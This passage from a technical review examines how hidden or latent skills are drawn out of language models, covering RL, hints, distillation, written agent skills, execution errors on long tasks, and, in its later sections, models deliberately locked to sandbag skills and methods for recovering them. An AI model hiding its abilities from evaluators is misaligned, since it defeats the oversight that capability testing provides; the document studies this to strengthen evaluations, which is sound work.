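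Amani and colleagues tested AdaBack on a version of the parity task. For each of 16 input bits, the model writes a bit of its own choice, followed by the exclusive-or of that bit, the input bit and the previous result. A random answer has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being entirely correct, but the chance rises to one half if everything except the last position is given. Amani and colleagues first fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 correct solutions. This taught it the format but not the rule, and ordinary RL afterwards made no further progress. Training with AdaBack on the same solutions succeeded in fewer than 700 updates. So demonstrations can also fail to teach a procedure, but may work when training uses them differently.

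They also used three versions of GSM8k, a collection of school-level word problems: the original, one with numbers in base 7, and one in which each problem combines two. The table shows results for a three-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Training | Original problems | Base 7 | Two problems joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 63.7% | 4.9% | 0.0% |
| Worked solutions, then RL | 72.7% | 45.4% | 42.7% |
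| AdaBack | 73.3% | 43.9% | 49.2% |
| Worked solutions, then AdaBack | 70.7% | 49.9% | 42.2% |

RL alone worked well on single problems but failed completely on pairs, even though pairs require no new mathematics. Fine-tuning on worked solutions before RL removed most of the difficulty, and AdaBack's further advantage was small and inconsistent. AdaBack did not help models that could already solve nearly all the training problems after a few RL updates.

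Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *QuestA*, tested a simpler schedule on harder mathematics. They selected problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model almost never solved and put the first half of a written solution in the prompt. After 100 training steps, they reduced the hint to the first quarter. They tested the model without hints on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. Its accuracy rose from 61.8 to 72.5 per cent on the 2024 problems and from 49.5 to 62.3 per cent on the 2025 problems. Out of 30 problems each year, the number it failed in all 32 attempts fell from 5 to 2 for 2024 and from 6 to 3 for 2025. A final stage of training without hints brought no further improvement.

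Fu found a similar benefit for the model that reads images. Before training, including half a solution in the prompt raised its accuracy from 7.2 to 34.4 per cent. After training with gradually fewer hints, it solved 51.4 per cent of unseen hard problems without hints, compared with 41.0 per cent after ordinary RL. Fu ran each method only once, so small differences between methods mean little. Hints had given no advantage in an earlier round with easier problems, where successes were less rare.

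AdaBack and QuestA both fall between outcome and step supervision, because the reward depends on the final answer but the prompt includes some of the correct steps. Their results show what a model can learn with access to solutions, not whether it could have discovered the procedure unaided.

### Does RL add new skills?

Some researchers doubt that RL usually teaches language models anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after RL, mainly on mathematics and programming. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given hundreds. The original models could also already produce the solutions that the trained models found. Yue and colleagues conclude that the abilities of models trained with current RL methods come from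 the original model and are limited by it.

RL can raise a model's score when it gets one attempt at each problem but lower its score when it gets many. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 2 per cent of the time. After RL, it solves the first 99 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 26 to 49.5 per cent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

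*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) supports the sceptical view with a test based on single attempts. It counts an improvement as new knowledge only if the original model finished eight attempts at the problem within the token limit and got all of them wrong. By this measure, RL mostly helps models finish within the limit and answer more reliably, and rarely lets them solve new problems. The measure may still overstate how much is new, because a model that solves a problem in 10 per cent of attempts has a 43 per cent chance of failing all eight.

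Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, object that benchmarks like those Yue and colleagues used contain many problems the original models can already solve, so models have little need to learn anything new during RL. They add that averaging scores over easy and hard problems can hide new skills. To test this, they invented 25 functions that change strings of letters, for example by removing repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names. They first taught an eight-billion-parameter Llama model what each function does, then used RL to train it on combinations of two functions, telling it only whether its final answer was right.

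They tested the model on combinations of functions that it had not seen combined in RL. Accuracy rose from 5 to about 30 per cent on three-function combinations, and from 1 to 15 per cent on four-function combinations. RL on single functions led to almost no success on these longer combinations. Fine-tuning on correct worked solutions to the two-function problems also helped little beyond two functions. Here, outcome supervision taught a general procedure better than demonstrations did. But the model already knew every function and learned only to combine them.

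Other results support the objection about averages. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed a fixed set of problems that the original model could not solve in 256 attempts, and some became solvable during ordinary RL. It also found that training on problems the model already often solved could lower its overall pass@256, which hides such gains. Li and colleagues similarly found that RL on easy problems reduced the number of problems their model could solve given many attempts, and that RL on hard problems increased it, though much more slowly.

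Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, argue that the apparent limits of RL come from pass/fail rewards and not from RL itself. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy

12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

The left side of the equation factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y). One factor is zero for 51 pairs and the other for 67, and both are zero at (0, 0), so the answer is 51 + 67 − 1 = 117. The model gave this answer in 3.9 per cent of attempts before training and 10.2 per cent after RL with a pass/fail reward. When the reward also included credit from a second language model for reaching any of five steps in a correct solution, the figure rose to 92.2 per cent.

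This experiment is weaker evidence for new skills than Clay and colleagues suggest. The model could already solve the problem about once in 25 attempts, and it was trained and tested on only that problem. Rewarding steps from a known solution is also a form of step supervision. In another version, the researchers first trained the model to avoid the right answer. It then stayed at 0 per cent with either reward, although it learned to reach some of the intermediate steps. The experiment does show that a poor result from pass/fail RL can greatly underestimate what a more informative reward would achieve.

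Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new capability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts RL as expanding a model's capabilities only if the trained model solves a problem that the original could not solve with any number of attempts. No finite experiment can establish that the original would never succeed. Li and Liu test whether an answer turns up within a realistic budget, which is more useful for judging what a developer or attacker could obtain. By that test, the DELTA and star-graph experiments are good evidence that RL can add a skill.

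The sceptics may still be right about ordinary RL on standard benchmarks, where most problems are already within the model's reach. In the experiments that produced new skills, the models had something to build on. The star-graph model could solve smaller graphs, the DELTA model could pass some test cases, and the string model knew the individual functions. None of these experiments shows a model learning a procedure through RL without easier problems, partial credit or hints.

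### Learning from a stronger model's solutions

A developer can avoid the search for a first success by training a model on solutions from another model that already has the skill. This is called distillation. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a large model, R1, with RL, then fine-tuned six smaller models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help. One of the six started from Qwen2.5-32B, to which DeepSeek also applied RL directly. DeepSeek reported that its distilled models did better than the smaller models it trained with RL alone, according to the review *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). The distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6 per cent on AIME 2024.

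The comparison suggests that the smaller models could carry out reasoning that they had not found on their own, though they might have found it with a longer run, easier problems or a more detailed reward. Distillation also gave them much more help than RL did, because R1's solutions contained the results of a compute-intensive search. Yue and colleagues likewise found that distillation could introduce new patterns of reasoning and expand the range of problems a model could solve. They did not find this for current RL methods.

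On joined and base-7 problems, Amani and colleagues found large gains from training on worked solutions before RL, which agrees with DeepSeek's results. Fu, however, found little benefit from a form of distillation in which a seven-billion-parameter teacher scored each token of the smaller model's own attempts. The distilled model solved 40.5 per cent of the unseen hard problems, against 41.0 per cent with ordinary RL. Fu's explanation is that a model that only imitates its teacher cannot surpass it. When Fu combined the teacher's scores with rewards for right answers and gradually phased out the teacher, the model solved 49.6 per cent.

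Distillation also requires a teacher that already has the skill. A developer testing the most capable model available may not have one, and would then have to rely on human solutions, easier problems or partial credit.

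## Giving a trained model written instructions at run time

Unlike fine-tuning, RL and distillation, written instructions don't change a model's parameters, so a tester can give the same model the same task with and without instructions and compare the scores.

Many language models now work as agents, using software that lets them read files, run commands and continue until they finish a task. An agent skill is a folder of written instructions for such a model, sometimes with scripts, templates or reference documents. At first the model receives only the name and a short description of each skill. It opens the full instructions if they seem relevant.

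### The same tasks with and without a skill

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) measured how much agent skills help on 87 professional tasks, such as finding flooded stations in river records, comparing hedge funds' official filings and detecting computer intrusions. Most of the tasks would take a specialist without AI between one and four hours, and 28 would take longer. An automatic test checks whether each result is right.

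Each skill had to explain how to solve a class of problems without giving the solution to a particular one, because a skill that contained the answer would make the comparison meaningless. Contributors took the skills from public collections or wrote them from earlier experience, independently of the benchmark. Automatic checks rejected a submission if its skill contained the task's file names, expected outputs or commands copied from the reference solution. The task descriptions did not say which skill to use. Such a skill corresponds to an explanation of the method in the long-division example, so whether it "provides the capability" is just as debatable.

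The researchers tested 18 combinations of model and agent software, with three attempts at each task in each condition. The average pass rate rose from 33.9 per cent without skills to 50.5 per cent with them. Every combination improved, but GLM 5.1 gained 25.7 percentage points while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained only 4.1, although it had the lowest score without skills and so the most room to improve. Some models may be too weak to carry out instructions that help others. The gain also depended on the agent software. With the same skills and nearly the same starting score, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code but 11.1 in OpenHands.

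| Field | Gain in points | Without skills | With skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
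| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most where pretraining text contains few examples of the necessary procedures. Models improved least in software engineering and mathematics, which are common in that text. The explanation is plausible, but nobody measured how often the procedures appear in the training data, and some fields have only a few tasks.

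The average gain probably overstates what skills do in ordinary use. Reviewers rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and they chose skills of well above average quality. The evaluation also did not compare skills with irrelevant text of the same length. These choices matter less for whether instructions can bring out performance that a model does not show unaided, and on many of these tasks instructions clearly can.

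### What the skills contained

In the river task, a model has to estimate how high the water must rise at each station to count as a flood. Without the skill, models used simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and only one of 54 attempts passed. With the skill, 37 passed. The skill specified the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, which US government hydrologists use, and gave the commands for fitting it. Since the method is standard, the models had probably seen it in pretraining. If so, they failed more because they didn't choose it than because they didn't know it.

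Some of the skills behind the largest gains included a working script with sensible settings, so the model did not have to carry out the procedure itself. Others described a quirk in a data source or the exact file format that the automatic test would accept. On one intrusion-detection task, the pass rate rose from zero to 81.5 per cent, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to such details about the data. The benchmark therefore measures the combined effect of procedures, facts, ready-made code and knowledge of what the test requires. A user could supply any of these, so the combined effect matters for safety, but only part of it is evidence that models can carry out procedures they could not find themselves.

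### Skills that models wrote for themselves

SkillsBench tested whether a model could work out the missing procedure and write the skill itself. In one session, the model saw the task and was told to write a skill for it without solving it directly. In a new session, the model attempted the task with that skill available. Scores were lower than with no skill at all.

| Model and software | No skill | Self-written skill | Human-written skill |
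|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Self-written skills lowered the scores by 8.1 to 11.5 points, while human-written ones raised them by 18.2 to 24.8. To find out what had gone wrong, Li and colleagues read the records of a small number of attempts, chosen because the conditions differed sharply. Their findings weaken the case for concluding from these scores that models can follow these procedures but cannot discover them.

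In 10 of 12 audited attempts with Codex and Gemini CLI, the records contain no sign that the model noticed the skill file it had written, so the file's quality could not have mattered. In Claude Code, writing the skill and solving the task were two sessions within one attempt, and the writing sometimes used up the effort needed for the task. On a task that required exporting parts of a 3D scene, the model evidently knew the procedure, because it produced a correct export while preparing the skill. It left the result in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task, and the attempt ended before it submitted anything.

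Some self-written skills contained mistakes stated as fact. One gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres and included a script to convert the measurements. The model ran the script without checking it and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The human-written skill included a warning against this assumption. But the benchmark's developers later changed the test to also accept the millimetre reading, so even this example depends partly on how an unclear task is interpreted.

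These explanations do not account for the whole drop. Models that never opened the skill file would get no benefit from it, but that does not explain why GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 11 points lower than with no skill. Diverted effort cannot explain that either, because the researchers generated the skills for these two models beforehand, in separate sessions. The audited attempts were unusual, and the models may have opened faulty skills more often in the unaudited ones.

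The experiment also gave the models little chance to learn. A person who writes good instructions has usually done the job many times and seen what goes wrong. The models had to write instructions for a task they were not allowed to solve, and they got no feedback on whether the instructions worked.

### Revising a skill after seeing it fail

In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (October 2026) gave GPT-6 Luna that feedback. The model starts with a skill that contains only general advice. It runs the skill on training tasks, reads the records to find out why attempts failed, and writes one or two revised versions. The system scores these versions, and a separate copy of the model reviews them. The model then picks one to develop further, within a limit of four new versions per skill. The instructions for this process are themselves a skill, which the model had improved in the same way. The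 same model revises the skills and later uses them, so the improvement does not come from a stronger teacher.

The table shows the results on 83 SkillsBench tasks, with five attempts at each.

| Skill available to GPT-6 Luna | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Self-written, without feedback | 42.9% |
| Human-written | 56.4% |
| Revised by the model, using the original revision instructions | 55.9% |
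| Revised by the model, using the improved revision instructions | 60.7% |

Skills that the model wrote without feedback again did not help, though the loss was smaller this time, at 2.6 points. With feedback, the same model wrote skills that beat the human-written ones. On 19 tasks it had never passed, unaided or with human help, the revised skills raised its pass rate to 30.5 per cent.

While revising a skill, the model could also read the automatic tests and reference solutions for the training tasks, so it did not have to discover everything from its failures. In the 3D-scene example, its notes mention the program that generated the correct answers, and that program showed how to assign each part to a group. The result shows that a model can turn solutions and failed attempts into instructions that help it later, but not that it could have found the procedures without the solutions.

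The method also did not improve the overall score in cybersecurity. GPT-6 Luna passed 51.4 per cent of attempts with the revised skills, the same as with none, and 68.6 per cent with human-written ones. The difference was only six successes in 35 attempts. With an older model, human-written skills again did better in this field, but with different agent software the revised skills did slightly better. A tester who relied on automatic revision alone could still miss abilities that an expert's instructions would reveal.

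### When the algorithm made no difference

Instructions do not always help. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, on puzzles of increasing size. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks take at least seven.

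The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, solved small puzzles but nearly always failed from about eight disks, which require 255 moves. Shojaee and colleagues then put the standard algorithm in the prompt. It moves everything above the largest disk to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, then puts the rest back on top of it. It moves each smaller stack the same way. Performance did not improve, and the models still failed at about the same number of disks. This surprised the researchers, because following an algorithm should take much less work than finding one.

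One reply is that the models already knew the algorithm, so supplying it could not have helped much. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They usually wrote a correct one, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. A full solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves, so no model could have produced the program by working through them all.

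Shojaee and colleagues answered this objection with a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping. Red and blue checkers stand on opposite sides of an empty square and have to change places by sliding forward or jumping over a checker of the other colour. Supplying an algorithm did not help here either. But the algorithm was a search that involved trying every legal move and going back from dead ends, so the model still had to find the solution.

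With three checkers of each colour, a more direct rule is that the colours take turns making 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1 moves. A colour never has more than one legal move, so this rule determines all 15 moves. The experiment did not test whether a rule like this would have helped models.

Lawsen also suggested that models stopped early because they expected the list of moves to be too long. This may have happened on the largest puzzles, but it cannot explain every failure. At roughly ten tokens per move, the solution for eight disks takes about 2,600 tokens, far below the limit of 64,000. With ten disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 100 of the 1,023 moves. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around eight disks.

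Another puzzle in the Apple study asked models to take pairs of people across a river under certain restrictions. The study mistakenly included versions with six or more pairs, which were impossible with the three-person boat provided. Given a boat that held four, which made these versions solvable, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with up to 100 pairs. The Apple researchers later dropped the impossible versions, but noted that the models they tested had mostly failed with just three pairs.

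### Mistakes in following a known plan

Occasional errors alone could explain the failures on larger towers. If a model gets each move right 99 per cent of the time and never corrects an error, it solves a five-disk tower in about 73 per cent of attempts, an eight-disk tower in about 8 per cent, and a ten-disk tower in about one in 29,000. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a constant error rate can look like a sudden loss of ability.

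*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task that measures only this kind of failure. The prompt contains a list of common words, each with a number. At every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "chair" is 25 and "grape" is −40, the total goes from 0 to 25 to −15. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning.

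All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they answered without a chain of thought, even the best model in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with records containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors there were, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Language models learn to continue text in the way it has begun, which may be why earlier mistakes lead to more. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

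Small improvements in reliability make a large difference on long tasks. If errors are independent and the model never corrects them, a model with accuracy p per step completes a task of H steps half the time when

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If errors are independent, a model with 99 per cent accuracy per step has a 50 per cent chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9 per cent accuracy the figure is 693 steps, and at 99.99 per cent it is about 6,900. These three models would score nearly the same on a benchmark of single steps.

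In another test, the models received many words at once and had to give the correct total at least 80 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. GPT-5's result works out to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. Adding numbers is easier to organise than the Tower of Hanoi, because a model can add them in groups, whereas each move of a disk depends on the moves before it. Even so, the result shows that a failure to follow a plan in early 2025 is weak evidence of what later models can do.

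Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that a constant error rate is too simple. They attribute mistakes to small inaccuracies in the model's attention heads. These inaccuracies add up over a long text, and the model writes a wrong token once their total passes a threshold. In one simple case of their formula, the chance of completing a task of length c without a mistake is

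accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where r measures how noisy the model is. The table compares this formula, with r set to 0.0001, with a constant error rate that gives the same accuracy at 100 steps.

| Steps | Constant error rate of 0.46% | Accumulating inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 91% | Nearly 100% |
| 50 | 79% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |

Under this account, a model's accuracy stays almost perfect up to a certain length and then drops steeply, with no change in how the model reasons. The full formula fitted most results from eight repetitive tasks and three models, including cases where the prompt supplied the algorithm, but it fitted poorly in some cases and failed completely in one. The fit shows that a steep drop in accuracy need not mean that reasoning has collapsed, though a good fit with two adjustable numbers does not prove that attention is the cause.

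### A million moves without a mistake

If slips are the problem, checking each step should help more than further explanation. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using a tower of 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They made a separate request for every move, so the model received the current position but not the long history. They also discarded answers with signs of trouble, such as a wrong format, because badly formatted answers are more likely to contain other mistakes.

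For each move, the system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Suppose the model is right 99 per cent of the time. Without voting, it would almost certainly make a mistake within a thousand moves. With voting, the chance of completing all the moves correctly is about 34 per cent if the required lead is three votes, and about 99 per cent if it is four. These figures assume that errors are independent; voting cannot correct a mistake that the model makes nearly every time.

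The system solved the puzzle without an error, and relatively small models without long reasoning were good enough. Sinha and colleagues had found that voting helped little, but they combined the results of long calculations, in which nearly every attempt might contain a mistake. Meyerson and colleagues took votes before a mistake could affect the next move. But they had to decide what counted as one step, which is much harder in most real work than in a puzzle.

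Lawsen's test showed that a model allowed to write and run code has a simpler way to solve this puzzle. Whether a task tests long execution therefore depends on which tools the model has.

### When instructions help

Instructions seem to work best when they are short and focused. In SkillsBench, tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, while those with four or more gained 10.1. Skills of short or standard length brought gains of 19.0 and 21.5 points, compared with 14.5 for detailed ones and 0.7 for the longest. A long document may contain conflicting advice or make the important part hard to find. But these figures compare different tasks, and only five tasks had skills in the longest group. Comparing short and long versions of the same skill would give stronger evidence.

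Instructions also help only if they provide something the model lacks. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm added nothing for models that could already write it as a program. An unnecessary instruction can also lead a model away from a method that works. Scores were lower with the skill on 13 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks, and Li and colleagues found in the records that models had attempted complicated procedures where a simpler approach would have been enough. But the largest drop was only four of 54 attempts, which could easily be chance.

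Finally, the model has to carry out each step reliably enough to finish the whole task. If it can't, a tester who tries only long tasks may wrongly conclude that the instructions taught it nothing.

Asking for more than the final answer can prevent this mistake. *LEAD* (2026) has the model write both its next move and the resulting position in the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. If the move is wrong, the model may need a clearer rule. If the move is right but the new position is wrong, the model has slipped in carrying out the rule, and a program that tracks the position would help more than a longer explanation.

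## Testing elicitation methods on models with deliberately hidden skills

When prompting or training fails to raise a model's score, a tester usually cannot tell whether the model lacks the skill or the method was too weak to bring it out. Researchers can check the method by trying it on a model that has a skill but does not normally show it. Greenblatt and colleagues built such models, which they called password-locked.

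Researchers hid a skill by taking a model that was good at a task and fine-tuning it on two sets of examples. Examples with a password in the prompt showed strong answers, and the rest showed answers from a much weaker model. The finished model does the task well with the password and badly without it. An evaluator who doesn't know the password then tries to recover the skill.

The researchers can enter the password to see how well the model really does the task, and grade the evaluator's method against that ceiling. A common grade is the share of the gap that the method closes:

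recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score)

If a model scores 20 per cent when locked, 70 per cent with the password and 60 per cent after elicitation, the method has recovered 80 per cent of the gap.

### From one demonstration to several hundred

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models of about seven billion parameters on four main tasks: writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining errors in programs, and answering multiple-choice exam questions. They then fine-tuned the locked models on good demonstrations without the password. On the three tasks with long answers, training many times on a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four.

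Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter demonstration contains very little information and is easy to memorize, whereas a whole program shows in many places that the model should now give its best answer.

Performance also recovered on problems the demonstrations did not cover. Training on one branch of mathematics unlocked the others. When a model was locked on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of one improved the other, even if each had its own password. On multiple-choice questions, the transfer varied by subject. This much transfer from so few examples suggests that the fine-tuning mostly switched the model back to giving good answers and taught it little about the subjects.

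Poor demonstrations limited how much of the hidden skill fine-tuning recovered, even when there were many of them. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, outperformed it but often remained far below their own full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of a real safety evaluation, in which Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Even good demonstrations may not suit the model. On the faulty programs, fine-tuning on reference explanations left the model far below its full ability, but fine-tuning on explanations from the strong version of the same model restored its performance almost completely.

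Greenblatt and colleagues used simple forms of RL for cases where an evaluator can check answers but has no good demonstrations. In one, the model answered 640 problems per round and trained on the best 64 answers. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and on explaining faults, provided the locked model was right often enough to begin with. It worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak model and rarely found a right answer. When the locked model produced random tokens, RL had no successes to reinforce.

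### Changing a model's internal activations

Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared more methods on password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game*. Fine-tuning worked best. Putting examples in the prompt worked moderately well, as did prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the beginning of the model's answer. Activation steering was not effective. This method adds a fixed pattern to the model's activations, the numbers it computes in each layer while processing text, to push it towards some behaviour.

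Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, where "sandbagged" means deliberately hidden, got much better results by setting an activation to a chosen value instead of adding to it. They recorded activations with and without the password and took the difference between the two averages as a direction, v. For an activation h, the method removes its component along v and replaces it with t, the average value in the unlocked state:

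new h = h − (h · v)v + tv

In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the component was about −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. As Le and colleagues raised it from the first value to the second, accuracy stayed low until about +31 and then rose steeply. The simpler method of setting the component to zero therefore usually stopped short of the threshold and recovered only about a third of the gap on average.

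They made this change in five layers of eleven password-locked models with up to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions it recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the gap, compared with 90 to 103 per cent for fine-tuning. When they varied the number of recordings on two of the models, two recordings with the password and two without were nearly enough.

But Le and colleagues needed these recordings of the unlocked model to find the direction and the target value, and a real evaluator would not have them. With recordings from school science questions, they recovered about 90 per cent of the gap on questions about hazardous knowledge. When they obtained the target without using the password, they recovered only about 28 per cent. So the experiment shows that a small sample of good behaviour can unlock much more of it, but an evaluator still has to find that sample.

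The method failed in several other cases:

- On programming, it recovered 92 to 105 per cent of the gap in three models specialized for code, but only 39 per cent in a general model, whose programming with the password also got worse.
- A direction from models that hid a skill in one way recovered about nothing in models that hid it in another way.
- It recovered nothing from models that Le and colleagues had both password-locked and "circuit-broken", which means trained so that their activations are disrupted whenever the password is missing. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19 per cent, although the models still performed well with the password.

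Hofstätter and colleagues introduced circuit-broken models as a harder test. On one they released, the new method seemed to recover 89 per cent of the gap when Le and colleagues looked only at which answer letter the model preferred. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and recovery fell to 35 per cent. A multiple-choice score can therefore make a method seem to have restored a skill that the model still can't use.

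### When fine-tuning does worse than prompting

Fine-tuning is not always the strongest method. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) measured which attention heads vary together as a model answers questions. They picked out the heads that lost the most connections to their usual group when the model was hiding a skill. They either switched these heads off or trained a small adjustment to each one, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

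The table shows Hofstätter and colleagues' accuracy results for four locked versions of Mistral, an open language model. The "Instruct" versions had extra training to follow instructions.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
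| Fine-tuning all parameters | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Adjusting selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

On the password-locked models, fine-tuning did much worse than putting five examples in the prompt. This conflicts with earlier results, including those of Hofstätter and colleagues on the same kind of model. The number of demonstrations may explain the difference. Elsewhere in the study, Niyigaba and colleagues compared training on four and sixteen demonstrations, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions.

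The new method clearly beat the prompting methods on only one of the four models, and switching off the selected heads while prompting added less than two percentage points. Niyigaba and colleagues also say they have not shown that the changed connections cause a model to hide its skill. But evaluators still have a practical reason to try several methods and keep the best score, since the table shows that prefilling was among the best methods on one circuit-broken model and the worst on the other.

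### Bringing out a skill or teaching it

When a method succeeds on a password-locked model, researchers know that it brought out an existing skill. They have to infer this for an ordinary model. For example, if an ordinary model fails all 100 test questions, then answers nearly all of them correctly after fine-tuning on ten other examples, those examples could have either brought out a skill or taught one.

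The measure of added information that Donoway and colleagues propose, called excess description length (EDL), can help to answer this. A correct answer to which the model gives probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits, so an answer with probability 1 in 1,024 has a surprise of 10 bits. As a formula, the measure is

EDL = (sum of the surprises at the n training answers, each measured just before training on it) − n × (the finished model's average surprise on new questions)

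How EDL per example changes as the training set grows matters more than total EDL. If the model already had the skill, the first examples provide most of what training adds, so EDL per example should fall steadily. If training has to build the skill, later examples may add more than earlier ones, so EDL per example may rise for a while.

For example, suppose two models both start with 10 bits of surprise at each answer and have none after ten examples. Model A's surprise falls almost immediately, while Model B's falls by one bit per example.

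| Training examples | Model A: surprise at a new answer | Model A: EDL per example | Model B: surprise at a new answer | Model B: EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 9.0 bits | 9 bits | 1.0 bits |
| 2 | 0 bits | 5.5 bits | 8 bits | 1.5 bits |
| 5 | 0 bits | 2.2 bits | 5 bits | 3.0 bits |
| 10 | 0 bits | 1.1 bits | 0 bits | 5.5 bits |

By this criterion, the examples probably brought out a skill in Model A and taught one to Model B. A tester who measured only accuracy before and after training would see no difference between the two models. A single run with ten examples would not be enough either, because the tester needs to compare training sets of different sizes. The tester should also score only the answer itself, because a model that is learning a new skill may learn the answer format first, which can make EDL per example fall early on.

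Experiments on real models support the measure. *Bits That Count* reports that eliciting a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar level, and that a single example is sometimes enough. Donoway and colleagues also taught a model a skill, such as multiplication, before measuring how much information it needed for a related task. This training cut that amount by a factor of 10 to 100 and changed the pattern from one typical of teaching to one typical of elicitation.

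However, a skill can require little information and still be hard to learn. In the fifty-bit parity problem, about 33 bits are enough to identify the ten hidden positions, fewer than the 55 bits that Model B absorbed. Yet ordinary gradient training would almost certainly not find those positions. A small EDL therefore does not prove that the model had the skill before training.

### How few parameters are enough

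Another approach limits how many of a model's parameters training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports the results of training only small, randomly chosen sets of parameters in models that have billions. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 per cent.

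A tester could repeat the fine-tuning on ten examples with only 100 trainable parameters. If most of the improvement returned, those parameters probably gave access to something the rest of the model already contained. If it returned only when training could change millions of parameters, the fine-tuning more likely taught the model the skill. The paper presents this as a possible way to distinguish bringing out a skill from teaching it, but doesn't give a cutoff for the number of parameters. A small change could also add the missing part of a procedure the model otherwise already had, and it is unclear which of the two that would be.

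### Whether the original model could have found the answer

Li and Liu ask instead whether the right behaviour was already within the original model's practical reach. They describe training with a formula borrowed from physics, where systems tend towards states of low free energy:

free energy = average energy of the responses + β × distance from the original model

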